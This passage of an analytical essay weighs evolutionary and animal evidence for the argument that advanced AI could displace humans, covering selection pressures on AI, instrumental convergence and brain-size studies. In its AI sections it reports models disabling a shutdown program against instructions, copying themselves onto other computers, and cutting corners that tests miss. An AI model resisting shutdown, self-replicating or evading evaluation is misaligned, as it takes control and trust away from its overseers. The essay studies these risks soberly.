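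In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), Dennett calls the four kinds caricatures and describes animals in between. A rat that falls ill just once after eating a food will then avoid it, as if it had foreseen the result of eating it again. But the rat relies so heavily on smell that people can easily trick it. Dennett describes this as a less demanding substitute for a model that involves more understanding.

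Godfrey-Smith thinks Dennett sometimes defines Popperian creatures too broadly. Dennett includes any animal that uses information from its surroundings to filter which new behaviours it tries. By that standard, simple association would be enough, so even a nematode worm with 302 neurons would count, because it can learn that one event predicts another. Godfrey-Smith reserves the term for creatures that can work out what an action would do before they take it. People can do this, and some mammals and birds might, but he thinks it isn't clear that any other animals can.

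In one of his examples, wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. An animal that learns associations will look for fruit the next time it feels wind. A Skinnerian animal might shake a branch by accident, get some fruit and do it again. An animal that reasons about causes could watch the wind and then shake a branch on purpose, even if it had never done so before. The psychologist Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle like this. The children worked out what to do from watching, while the crows learned only from rewards. This failure doesn't prove that crows can't reason about causes, since another task might suit them better.

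Godfrey-Smith also doubts that the upper stages of the ladder form a sequence, because social learning is more widespread than internal testing and so can't be a later stage that depends on it. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful here because one animal can have several kinds of advantage. A rat, for example, has a Darwinian advantage in its teeth and a Skinnerian one in its knowledge of which foods to avoid.

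### Why a clade is not an agent

Saying that "rodents outcompeted multituberculates" makes the rodents sound as if they had a strategy. Biologists often talk this way, and in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) the philosopher Samir Okasha examines when this is justified. In a review of the book, Wilson gives the example of a cactus, whose spines biologists can treat as a strategy for surviving plant-eaters even though a cactus has no thoughts. Okasha accepts this way of speaking when an organism's traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, its fitness. He calls this condition unity of purpose. Groups seldom meet it because their members have conflicting interests, so he counts a group as an agent only when it works almost like a single organism.

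The biologist Andy Gardner disagrees with Okasha on many points. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), he argues that treating something as an agent should be judged by whether it yields predictions that biologists can check. But he too sets a strict condition for treating a group as an agent. There must be little or no natural selection within the group, as when all its members are genetically identical.

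A clade fails both tests by a wide margin. Rodents, for example, compete with one another, and selection among them never stops. A squirrel gains nothing by leaving seeds for a mouse, even if doing so would help rodents as a whole. Wilson objects that unity of purpose is a matter of degree, since people have conflicting desires and still count as agents. That is a fair criticism of a sharp cut-off, but a clade has almost no unity of purpose.

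Even the cactus counts as an agent only in a loose sense. An agent in the stricter sense needs some representation of its rival and a policy that coordinates its actions against that rival. A rat can notice an animal eating its food, but no part of the rodent clade tracked multituberculates or changed tactics where they survived. If the dog family had been an agent, it could have kept some species small and omnivorous to reduce its risk of extinction. Its extinct subfamilies seem instead to have evolved toward large meat-eaters.

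### Harm without aim

A newcomer can destroy an incumbent without being an agent. The chytrid fungus wiped out dozens of amphibian species without having any mental representation of them. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry similarly points out that viruses can do enormous harm without wanting to. Agents also do harm they don't intend. For example, people who clear a forest for crops usually don't mean to harm the gorillas in it.

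The record of clades can be relevant even though clades have no goals, but their lack of goals matters when an incumbent has a refuge. If a valley is too dry for an invading weed, its native plants are safe as long as it stays dry, but a farmer who wants the valley can irrigate it. Many incumbents in the biological record survived in places or ways of life that their rivals couldn't take over. An agent with a reason to take over those refuges might have found a way, so the record may overstate how safe incumbents would be from such an agent.

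The comparison may also be too alarming, because an agent that plans can foresee the harm it would do and decide not to do it, whereas the fungus can't decide to spare the last frogs. In 1982, for example, the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling, which had nearly wiped out several species. How much danger planning adds therefore depends on what the planner wants.

### Will competition make AI selfish?

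Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to give AI dangerous goals. His argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* rests on three conditions for natural selection proposed by the biologist Richard Lewontin. According to Boudry and Friederich's summary in *The Selfish Machine?*, individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. None of these conditions requires DNA. AI models vary, companies copy successful models and drop others, and new versions keep many features of earlier ones.

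Hendrycks thinks this process will favour selfish AIs. He compares an AI told not to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options and will sometimes do better, so companies under pressure will tend to adopt it. They will also hand over more decisions to AIs, because human checks are slow and expensive. A careful developer might build an altruistic AI, but would lose business to less scrupulous developers.

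Boudry and Friederich, both philosophers, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or didn't let them mate, and most dogs are now docile. Natural selection tends to produce selfishness, but under domestication the result depends on what the breeder wants. People still decide which AI models to build, release and withdraw, and most customers want obedient ones. Engineers also make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rival companies, which makes AI development even less like evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich don't equate domestication with safety, since some breeders want fighting dogs and an army may want lethal AI.

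Boudry and Friederich also reply to the argument that competition will erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators enforce standards. Nuclear power has become safer too. They acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that its developers understand it less well. An AI that misbehaves only when nobody is looking may also escape the penalties that follow a plane crash, which everyone notices.

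The domestication that Boudry and Friederich describe could operate during testing, while the selfish selection that Hendrycks describes operates at release. In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 candidate models, and 100 of them cut corners when they can get away with it. Tests catch 90 of these, so only ten of the 910 models that pass, or about 1%, cut corners, down from 10% at the start. The developer then releases the 20 models that score highest for usefulness. If cutting corners has helped all ten into the top 20, half of the released models cut corners.

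Boudry and Friederich argue that deceiving developers can't explain where an AI's selfishness came from, because an AI must already be selfish to hide its selfishness. This is a good reply to the claim that selection alone would build up selfishness from nothing, but it doesn't rule out selfishness arising in some other way. They also acknowledge that deceptive AI could be catastrophic without natural selection.

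In the 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. But they are more worried than Boudry. In a passage he quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they object that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, while developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other species. Boudry replies that developers have improved chess programs for decades without making them harder to control. That is weak evidence, because a chess program can only play chess, and playing better doesn't help it evade its owner.

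*Reply to Boudry* (Müller et al., 2026) adds that developers can test only how a complex AI behaves, and that such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders also selected for behaviour without understanding genes. They did, but breeding a few bad dogs would not have been catastrophic.

All of them agree that AIs reproducing without supervision would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild. Selection would then favour the AIs best at spreading and surviving, and attempts to remove them would favour those hardest to remove. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and points out that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. A parasite that needs living hosts dies out without them. But an AI would have that reason to spare people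 only while it needed them to run power stations and make chips. The chytrid fungus could exterminate some of its host species because it could live in others.

In its press release on *Evolvable AI*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that AIs could improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. That would make the process faster but also less like blind selection, and Boudry and Friederich expect very intelligent AIs to direct their own development. This would not reassure anyone who doubts that those AIs would start with good goals. Boudry (2025) reports in *The Selfish Machine* that Friederich now worries less about evolution making AI selfish but still takes other catastrophic scenarios seriously.

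### Do most goals reward power?

The *instrumental convergence* thesis offers a reason to expect dangerous AI that doesn't depend on natural selection. It holds that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. The EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Stuart Russell illustrates self-preservation with a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't fetch the coffee afterward.

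A simple model shows why such goals might be common. An agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If it ranks the ten outcomes at random, there is a 90% chance that its favourite is one of the nine. Most such agents would stay on, although none values survival for its own sake. Resources have a similar effect because they make more outcomes available.

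However, real AIs don't get their goals at random, because training shapes what they aim at and which plans they consider. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that nobody can predict bad outcomes from the range of possible plans without also saying how AIs tend to choose among them.

The thesis also has weak and strong versions, because an agent may have some reason to protect itself and a better reason not to. A coffee-fetching robot should leave its off switch alone if there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes, but a 5% chance that its owner will stop it for tampering with the switch. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for AI disempowering humanity needs a strong version of the thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. The step from "power is useful" to "this agent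 will take power from everyone" does need more support, and is easiest to defend for an agent with large, long-term goals and a good chance of success.

In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay for Human Progress, Boudry rejects the thesis's view of goals. He argues that people imagine AI goals as permanent and unconditional because evolved creatures have goals like that. A chess program tries to win but doesn't resist when someone unplugs it. Developers could give an AI goals that apply only while it is running and that new instructions always override. They could also reduce its reward to zero if it resists a shutdown.

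A goal that applies only while an agent is on can still reward staying on, depending on its wording. For example, an agent that earns a point for every accurate forecast it makes while running can earn more by running longer. A penalty for resisting shutdown removes that incentive only if people can detect the resistance. Boudry has refuted the claim that a capable AI must care about survival, but the instrumental convergence thesis is only that capable AIs tend to. Companies also have commercial reasons to build agents that finish long tasks despite obstacles.

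The claim that an agent will protect its goals from change faces a separate objection. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that an agent that gives up a goal doesn't fail to pursue any goal it has, because it no longer has that one, so rationality about means doesn't forbid the change. One possible reply is that the agent still has the goal beforehand. If it wants coffee now and expects its owner to reprogram it to make tea, it can foresee that the change will lead to less coffee. The objection also does little to weaken the case that an agent will avoid shutdown, since being switched off can stop an agent from achieving a goal it still has.

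### How goal-directed are current models?

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how fully AI models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. They first tested the skills needed for parts of a task, then compared each model's result on the whole task with what those skills should have allowed. A model that could score 90 points but scores 60 is capable but not fully goal-directed. Most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored below what their skills should have allowed. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts changed it only moderately.

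*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split their errors into a systematic part and a random part. A model that pursued the wrong goal should keep making the same kind of error, while a confused model should make different errors each time. If the right answer is 10, a model that answers 14 every time has a purely systematic error. One that alternates between 6 and 14 has the same average squared error, 16, but all of it is random. The random share grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and in several settings they were less consistent.

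This result is evidence against the view that current AI is a single-minded schemer. But it concerns failures, and a model that fails less often may pursue its goals effectively even if its remaining failures are random. Both studies also used models that are now well behind the best. METR's measurements suggest that newer models can complete much longer tasks, which usually requires keeping to a goal for longer.

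Boudry's claim that language models are indifferent to being shut down is testable. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple problems and warned them that a program would shut down their computer before they finished. Several models sometimes disabled the program, even when instructed not to interfere. In some set-ups, one did so in up to 97% of trials. The rate varied greatly with the wording of the instructions, which fits Boudry's view that such behaviour depends on context and doesn't reveal a stable wish to survive. But the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't require such a wish. A model that disables a shutdown program in order to finish its problems is acting roughly as Russell's coffee-fetcher would.

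The ability to reproduce is a separate matter, and some models already have it. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, and a 2026 experiment in which models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. These results make ferality more feasible. They don't show that AIs have begun to evolve in the wild, which would also require copies that vary and compete over many generations.

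### Humans plan too

Unlike mammoths, people can study an attacker, warn other groups and invent defences, so the fate of animals that met human hunters may be a poor guide to how people would fare against AI. Boudry comes close to this objection in a footnote. He grants that humans helped to exterminate many large animals, but attributes this to a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and "large and dumb animals". He adds that feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated AIs on the human side.

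Humans can plan, so they can respond to a threat they have only imagined. They also build AI systems, own the computers those systems run on and can test them before release. Animals had none of these advantages against humans. The record of animals losing to humans therefore probably overstates the danger that AI poses to humans.

Being able to plan isn't enough to beat a better planner. Chess grandmasters study their opponents and think many moves ahead, but they still lose to good programs. Under the Elo system, which rates the strength of chess players, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points in their games, and a player rated 800 below can expect about 1%.

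Chess also gives both players equal material and lets each see the whole board. A strong player can beat a program that starts with too few pieces, and people would start a conflict with AI with almost all the pieces. But they might not see the whole board, because an AI could have plans they knew nothing about. They might also give up some of their starting advantage by letting AI run more of the economy.

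Humanity is also not a single agent. Its members plan, but countries and companies compete, and each may keep using an AI that endangers them all for fear of falling behind. By Gardner's test, a group of identical copies is closer to being one agent than humanity is. Copies of an AI model resemble such a group, but imperfectly, because each copy may have its own task. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who points out that one AI system may consist of dozens of specialised models that run briefly, with no lasting, unified entity behind them. Such AIs might have as much trouble coordinating as people do.

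Domesticated AIs could help make up for human weaknesses by monitoring other AIs at a speed and scale that people can't match. But they would need to be nearly as capable as the AIs they monitored, and people would need good reason to trust them. If the same training methods produced both, a hidden fault in one might well be in the other.

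## Whether larger-brained animals do better

If learning and planning carry over to new conditions better than physical traits such as teeth do, more intelligent animals should cope better when their surroundings change. Biologists mostly test this by comparing brain sizes, because nobody has given hundreds of species the same intelligence test.

### Relative brain size

A cow has a much larger brain than a rat, but it also has a much larger body. Biologists therefore use relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain mass with the mass expected for its body weight. *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) estimates the expected mass from data on 663 mammal species and finds that brain mass rises with roughly the two-thirds power of body mass. A mammal eight times as heavy as another should then have a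 brain about four times as heavy (8^(2/3) = 4). If its brain is six times as heavy, its relative brain size is about 1.5 times the other's.

Relative brain size is a weak proxy for intelligence. Brains also handle sight, smell and movement, so a species may have a large brain because it has a keen sense of smell. Relative size may also be the wrong measure to use. In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues reported that overall brain size, uncorrected for body size, best predicts cognitive ability across non-human primates.

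Fossils add further errors, because palaeontologists have to estimate brain size from the space inside the skull and body weight from bones. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, showed that earlier researchers had estimated the body sizes of older and younger fossil whales inconsistently, which created a false pattern in the whales' relative brain size.

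Bird species with large brains for their body size invent more new ways of feeding. *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size* (Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues, 2009) attributes this mainly to new techniques. But animals' scores on different mental tasks are only weakly correlated, so a larger brain may help with some problems and not others.

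### The cognitive buffer hypothesis

Many biologists think that large brains evolved because they let animals survive changing conditions by adjusting their behaviour, an idea called the cognitive buffer hypothesis. A thick coat protects an animal only from cold, but an animal that can learn may find new food after a drought or avoid a new predator. In support, Klotz cites *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, a study of 220 bird species that found lower death rates in those with larger brains relative to body size.

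If the hypothesis is right, brains should be larger where conditions vary more. In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) estimated the brain sizes of 1,217 species by filling skulls with lead shot, and used satellite data to see how much plant growth varied across each species' range. Among birds that stay in one region all year, those in more variable places had relatively larger brains. However, environmental variation accounted for only 4% of the differences in brain size, though it accounted for 44% among owls.

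The team couldn't rule out that the birds already had large brains when they moved into variable places. Later work by Trevor Fristoe and Carlos Botero, described in Birding Wire, supports this order of events. They found that large brains had often evolved in stable habitats and that birds with large brains were then better at colonising unpredictable ones, which would mean the advantage carried over from one kind of habitat to another.

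But brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to grow, so large-brained mammals tend to have longer pregnancies and wean their young later. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which researchers bred guppies for large or small brains. The large-brained lines had 19% fewer offspring. Without some offsetting benefit, that would be a selection coefficient of about −0.19, a very large disadvantage. To have as many offspring, a large-brained guppy would need about 1.23 (1/0.81) times as many chances to breed.

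Animals can also cope with change in ways that need little intelligence, even where flexible behaviour should be most useful. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* (Fristoe and Botero, 2019) compares 1,280 non-migratory bird species. Regions with harsh, unpredictable winters had more species with very large brains and more with very small brains than expected by chance, and almost none in between. Grouse, which are typical of the small-brained group, live on buds, twigs and conifer needles. These are easy to find even in deep snow but need a large gut to digest. Small-brained birds in these regions also tend to have large bodies, which hold heat and fat, and to lay many eggs, so that their numbers recover after a bad winter.

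### Animals moved to new regions

People have released animals all over the world, often in places with unfamiliar food, predators and weather. If large brains help animals cope with change, larger-brained species should establish lasting populations more often.

In *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (2005), Daniel Sol and colleagues examined more than 600 introductions of birds to new regions. Species with larger brains for their body size established themselves more often. These species also found food in more inventive ways, which suggests that larger brains helped by changing the birds' behavior.

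The 2008 study of mammals covered 66 species and 446 introductions, 343 of which (77%) succeeded. Again, species with relatively larger brains succeeded more often. The log-odds of success rose by an estimated 1.45 (standard error 0.64) for each unit of relative brain size on a logarithmic scale. For a species with a 77% chance of success, a brain twice the expected size would raise that chance to about 84% if the scale uses base-10 logarithms, or 90% if it uses natural ones. The true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. When Sol and colleagues allowed for the number of animals released and the range of habitats each species used, the estimate rose to 1.94.

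Absolute brain size made no difference to the mammals' success. This is a problem for the hypothesis if Deaner and colleagues are right that absolute size predicts intelligence better than relative size does, at least in primates. Either their finding doesn't extend to other mammals, or relative brain size helps for reasons other than intelligence.

Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, repeated the test on reptiles and amphibians, using 561 introductions of 72 species. Larger brains were associated with success in six of the world's seven biogeographic realms (large regions with distinct animals and plants). Of those six, only three had a range of plausible effects that excluded zero: the Palearctic (roughly Europe and northern Asia), the Nearctic (North America) and the Neotropics (Central and South America). The range included zero in Oceania, Indomalaysia and the Afrotropics.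 Indomalaysia had only one recorded failure and the Afrotropics only two, so the steep effects estimated there depend on very few cases.

In Australasia, smaller-brained species did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food is scarce there, so a large brain uses too much energy. This fits the drawbacks of large brains described above, but the team proposed it after seeing the result and hasn't tested it. They also point out that reptiles and amphibians have no direct equivalent of the forebrain that mammals and birds use for complex thinking. Better senses or coordination might explain their results just as well as better learning does.

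Fish didn't fit the pattern. John Drake found no link between brain size and success in 39 introduced species, according to Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species*. Fish that provide parental care, by guarding their eggs or bearing live young, were more likely to succeed, according to the University of Georgia's *Ecologist unlocks more of the mystery surrounding invasive species*.

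Together, the introductions are moderately good evidence that larger brains help land vertebrates survive somewhere new. They are much weaker evidence for the second-species argument, which is about what happens to the species already there. A deer population that settles successfully in New Zealand may or may not harm the native animals, and none of these studies measured whether larger-brained arrivals did more damage. A species can also do great damage without a brain, as the chytrid fungus did when it devastated hundreds of species.

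### Who died out in the last ice age

Extinctions test the same idea in species that were already established. During the Late Quaternary, from about 115,000 to 500 years ago, many of the world's large mammals went extinct. The climate was changing quickly and human hunters were spreading, and researchers still disagree about how much each contributed.

Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared 50 extinct mammal species with 291 living ones. At a given body size, the living species' brains were 83% larger. The gap shrank to 53% when the team accounted for differences between orders, such as carnivores and primates, and to 14% when they accounted for the species' full family tree.

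The figures differ so much because whole groups of very large animals with small brains for their size went extinct, including ground sloths, glyptodonts (relatives of armadillos, some weighing over a tonne) and the giant marsupials of Australia. But the sloths shared many other traits, any of which might have caused their extinction. The 14% figure is the safest of the three because it comes closest to comparing animals that are otherwise alike.

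In the team's extinction model, a brain just 14% larger at the same body size lowered the odds of extinction by almost half. But body size mattered more. It alone explained 81% of the variation in which species died out, and adding brain size raised this to 84%.

Geography makes the result harder to interpret. The giant sloths and marsupials lived in South America and Australia, where animals had no experience of human hunters. Dembitzer and colleagues contrast the extinct American mastodon, which had a relatively small brain, with the large-brained elephants that survive today. But the surviving elephants live in Africa and Asia, where elephants had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for far longer, and that experience may have protected them more than their brains did.

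### Why large brains now look like a burden

Among living mammals, the pattern seems to reverse. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues studied 474 species and measured each one's risk of extinction by its status on the Red List, the standard international register of threatened species. They drew 36 diagrams of how brain size, body size, reproduction and population density might affect one another and extinction risk, then tested which fitted the data. In those that fitted best, larger brains went with longer pregnancies and later weaning, which in turn went with greater risk. They found no direct effect of brain size except in primates, where larger brains went with greater risk even after allowing for slow reproduction.

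"No direct effect" means that none could be detected in the data. In one version of the analysis, the estimate for brain size was 0.41, with a plausible range from −1.07 to 2.11, which is consistent with either a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. Among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, the estimated direct effect was protective, but this could easily be due to chance.

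Other studies also find a higher extinction risk in large-brained species. *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* describes an analysis of several hundred living mammal species in which those with relatively larger brains were more likely to be endangered, especially among small species. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* found that larger-brained species were at greater risk from farming, hunting and building.

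Dembitzer and colleagues found that large brains were an advantage overall, even though they didn't adjust for the cost of slow reproduction. Their disagreement with Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues therefore can't quite be explained by saying that one study measured the benefits of large brains and the other measured the costs. Large brains seem to have helped overall in the period Dembitzer and colleagues studied but to be a disadvantage now, and a change in the threat could explain that.

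Suppose that a small-brained species can grow by 30% a year when its numbers are low, and a large-brained one by only 10%. A new kind of hunter arrives with spears. The large-brained animals soon learn to keep away and lose 8% of their number each year, while the others lose 40%. The small-brained population then shrinks by 22% a year (1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78), and the large-brained one grows by about 1% (1.1 × 0.92 = 1.01). Thousands of years later, people have rifles and are clearing the forest. No behaviour that either species can learn is much use, and both lose 15% a year. Now the small-brained species grows by about 10% a year and the large-brained one shrinks by 6.5%, which halves its numbers in about a decade. (All of these figures are invented.)

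The two studies also covered different sets of animals. A sample of living mammals includes only species that survived the ice age. If small brains helped drive the slow-breeding giants extinct, the small-brained species that remain will tend to be the ones that breed fast or have some other protection.

Part of the modern result may come from how the Red List measures decline. One of its main criteria is how far a species has declined over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. A species that declines by 2% a year and has a generation length of three years loses 18% over ten years, which is too little to count as threatened on this criterion. At the same rate, a species with a generation length of 15 years loses 60% over 45 years and can count as endangered. Slow breeders therefore look worse partly by definition. They also recover more slowly, so this probably doesn't explain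 the whole result.

Being smarter than most animals may have helped a species against early hunters with spears, but it seems to offer little protection against people who can kill from a distance with rifles. This is discouraging for an incumbent facing a cleverer rival.

### Bodies before brains

After an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs (except birds) 66 million years ago, mammals took over many of their ways of life. *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Bertrand, Shelley et al., 2022) found that mammals' bodies grew before their brains did, although people have often assumed that larger brains made the takeover possible. The researchers scanned fossil skulls from the Paleocene, the ten million years after the impact, and from the Eocene, which followed (28 and 96 specimens respectively, according to SABC News).

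Relative brain size fell at first because bodies were growing faster than brains. If a lineage's body becomes eight times as heavy and its brain only doubles, the brain is half the size expected for that body. Several groups independently evolved large relative brain sizes later, in the Eocene. Bertrand points out that large brains need a lot of energy, and thinks that in the upheaval after the impact they would probably have harmed any mammals that didn't need them to get food. According to the Royal Belgian Institute of Natural Sciences' *Mammals put brawn before brains to survive post-dinosaur world*, her team considers it misleading to say that big brains always help animals survive extinctions or enter new environments.

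The fossils make it unlikely that mammals rose to prominence by being more intelligent than their competitors. But the asteroid had already removed the dominant animals, so the case has little bearing on whether larger brains help when such competitors are still present. The team also suggests only that the benefits of larger brains didn't outweigh their drawbacks at the time. Brains did become much larger once the empty habitats had filled up, as one would expect if they are more useful when there are more rivals.

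### Klotz's case against intelligence

Klotz goes much further, arguing that nobody has shown that general intelligence helps a species survive longer, and that it may do the opposite. The longest-lived lineages have lacked it, the brainiest animals have also died in mass extinctions, and humans have invented several ways to destroy themselves. He concludes that even an AI with goals that suit humans would inherit the same self-destructive tendency.

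His comparison of ages is unfair to humans. Horseshoe crabs have lasted 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, but they are a clade, and a clade survives as long as any of its species does. It would be fairer to compare one species with another, or horseshoe crabs with primates, which have existed for well over 50 million years.

Even a fair comparison would reveal very little, because we don't yet know how long humans will last. Suppose that a typical mammal species lasts a million years and runs the same risk of extinction at every moment. The chance that it is still alive after 300,000 years is then e^(−0.3), or 74%. If intelligence doubled the risk, the chance would be 55%, and if intelligence halved it, 86%. Humans would probably still be here in all three cases, so their survival is weak evidence for any of them. Klotz accepts that 300,000 years of human existence is too short to settle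 the matter, and this is the strongest part of his paper. But it weakens his suggestion that intelligence is harmful as much as it weakens the usual assumption that intelligence is good.

Picking out the oldest lineages is also a problem, because nearly all lineages lack general intelligence. The oldest ones would therefore almost certainly lack it even if it were an excellent way to survive. Klotz acknowledges some survivorship bias, but replies that at least some unintelligent lineages have lasted for hundreds of millions of years and no intelligent one has. That is true, but no intelligent lineage began long enough ago to have done so.

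Klotz's argument from mass extinctions relies on studies that didn't measure cognition. Palaeontologists have found that small bodies, varied diets and burrowing helped animals survive the end-Cretaceous extinction. Klotz finds it "independently telling" that intelligence isn't on their list, but these studies couldn't have shown whether it helped. Varied diets may even have been linked to intelligence. Sayol and colleagues note that birds with broader diets tend to have larger brains and to innovate more. The same could have been true of some survivors 66 million years ago, though no one has shown that it was.

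No animal alive at the time had general intelligence in the human sense, either. Klotz grants that a more intelligent species might deflect an asteroid, but replies that none has yet done so. This supports his claim that the record contains no evidence that intelligence is an advantage, but it doesn't make the record evidence against one. The one extinction study that compared brains directly, by Dembitzer and colleagues, found that larger brains helped animals survive, and Klotz doesn't discuss it. He cites Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues and calls their finding "direct evidence" that intelligence may be harmful, although the harm they found was mostly indirect and concerned brain size rather than intelligence.

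Klotz also claims that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that endangers the species using it, which he calls the existential risk paradox. He argues that intelligent species learn to destroy themselves soon after they become civilised, because humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. But humans are the only case he has. It is also doubtful that intelligence is the only such strategy. Cyanobacteria, which head Klotz's own list of durable organisms, may have set off a near-global glaciation by changing the atmosphere. Only humans seem able to see such a danger coming, which gives them some chance of avoiding it.

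### Why chimpanzees don't rule mice

Chimpanzees don't control mice and elephants don't control moths, as we would expect if intelligence brought power over other species. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* makes the same point using lions and leopards, which live alongside chimpanzees and quite often kill them, despite presumably being less clever. Its author knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area dominates the rest, and suspects that humans dominate because of a difference in kind.

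Some of these examples are weaker than they look, because an animal may have power over another species but no reason to use it. An elephant, for instance, has nothing to gain from controlling moths. Chimpanzees do hunt monkeys, and at one site in Uganda they seem to have hunted red colobus heavily enough to make the monkeys scarce. Leopards are a better example, since chimpanzees would benefit greatly from getting rid of them.

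The usual reply is that intelligence has this effect only above a threshold, where the cleverer species can overcome nearly any physical disadvantage through invention. Below the threshold, a cleverer animal is only a bit better at finding food or avoiding danger, and strong jaws can easily outweigh that. This would explain why the brain-size studies find such modest effects, since all their animals are below the threshold.

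The reply fits the facts, but it was devised to do so. Only humans are above the proposed threshold, so the evidence for it is just the human case, which the wider record was supposed to supplement. The reply also implies that the studies of introduced deer and extinct sloths provide hardly any information about AI, whatever they find.

The animal evidence fits better with a threshold at a fixed level of ability than with one that depends on how far a species is ahead of others. The gap between an elephant and a moth is enormous, as is the one between a chimpanzee and a mouse, but neither has led to anything like human control. If a large enough gap were sufficient, an AI far enough ahead of humans would dominate them. But if the threshold is a fixed level, humans have already reached it, and an AI that reached it too would need some further advantage to do to humans what humans did to other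 animals.

That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a higher threshold that humans haven't reached, or the possibility that the more capable side usually wins contests above the first threshold. The post's author considers it an open question whether such a divide separates humans from future AI, and sees no good reason to be 90% confident that one does. Several people who replied to the post think humans crossed the first threshold by accumulating knowledge over generations, and only partly by having better brains.

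## What gave Homo sapiens its advantage

If humans came to dominate other animals mainly by accumulating knowledge over generations, individual intelligence may have mattered less than the second-species argument assumes. Researchers who study human evolution have debated this for decades, and their two main accounts suggest different things to watch for in AI.

### The cognitive niche

Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, and most organisms have evolved defences such as armour, speed or poison. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010) that humans overcome these defences by reasoning about cause and effect. They can devise a trap or a way to wash out a poison within their own lifetimes, which gives them the learner's advantage described earlier over rivals that can only evolve. Pinker takes the idea and its name from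 a 1987 paper by John Tooby and Irven DeVore.

One of Pinker's examples is a real version of the burrow problem discussed earlier. Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon smoke armadillos out of tunnels that run for many yards. They burn crusts from old termite nests, which smoulder for a long time, then find the other exits by watching for smoke and seal them with earth. They listen at the ground for movement and dig. On one hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described, the hunters dug several holes and found nothing. One of them then knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the tunnel and twirled it, so that the others could hear where the knot was. They dug there and found the armadillo. Pinker says the hunters inherited some of this technique and improvised some of it on the spot.

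Pinker thinks language and cooperation between unrelated people also contributed, by making reasoning more valuable, because people lose little by sharing what they know. Someone who teaches others to fish, for example, can still fish. His account therefore includes social learning, mostly as a way of spreading what people have worked out, but he sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role beyond what we ordinarily call history.

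Some of Pinker's evidence fits either account. Among hunter-gatherers, men eat more than they produce until about 18, and their output peaks at 32. Hunting evidently takes years to master, but a young hunter could spend those years reasoning or copying his elders. Pinker also expects to find that natural selection favoured genes for intelligence, language and social behaviour. He cites *FOXP2*, a gene involved in speech whose human version differs in two places from the version in great apes. But in 2007 geneticists found both changes in Neanderthals, the closest rival of *Homo sapiens*, so these changes can't explain what set the two apart.

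Foragers never needed chemistry or law, yet their descendants can learn both. Pinker suggests that people reuse their reasoning about space and force for abstract subjects. For example, they can infer that a ball that has moved to another place is no longer at the first, and in the same way that the first person no longer has money that has passed to another. A mind that can reason this way has an advantage in conditions its ancestors never met.

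### The cultural niche

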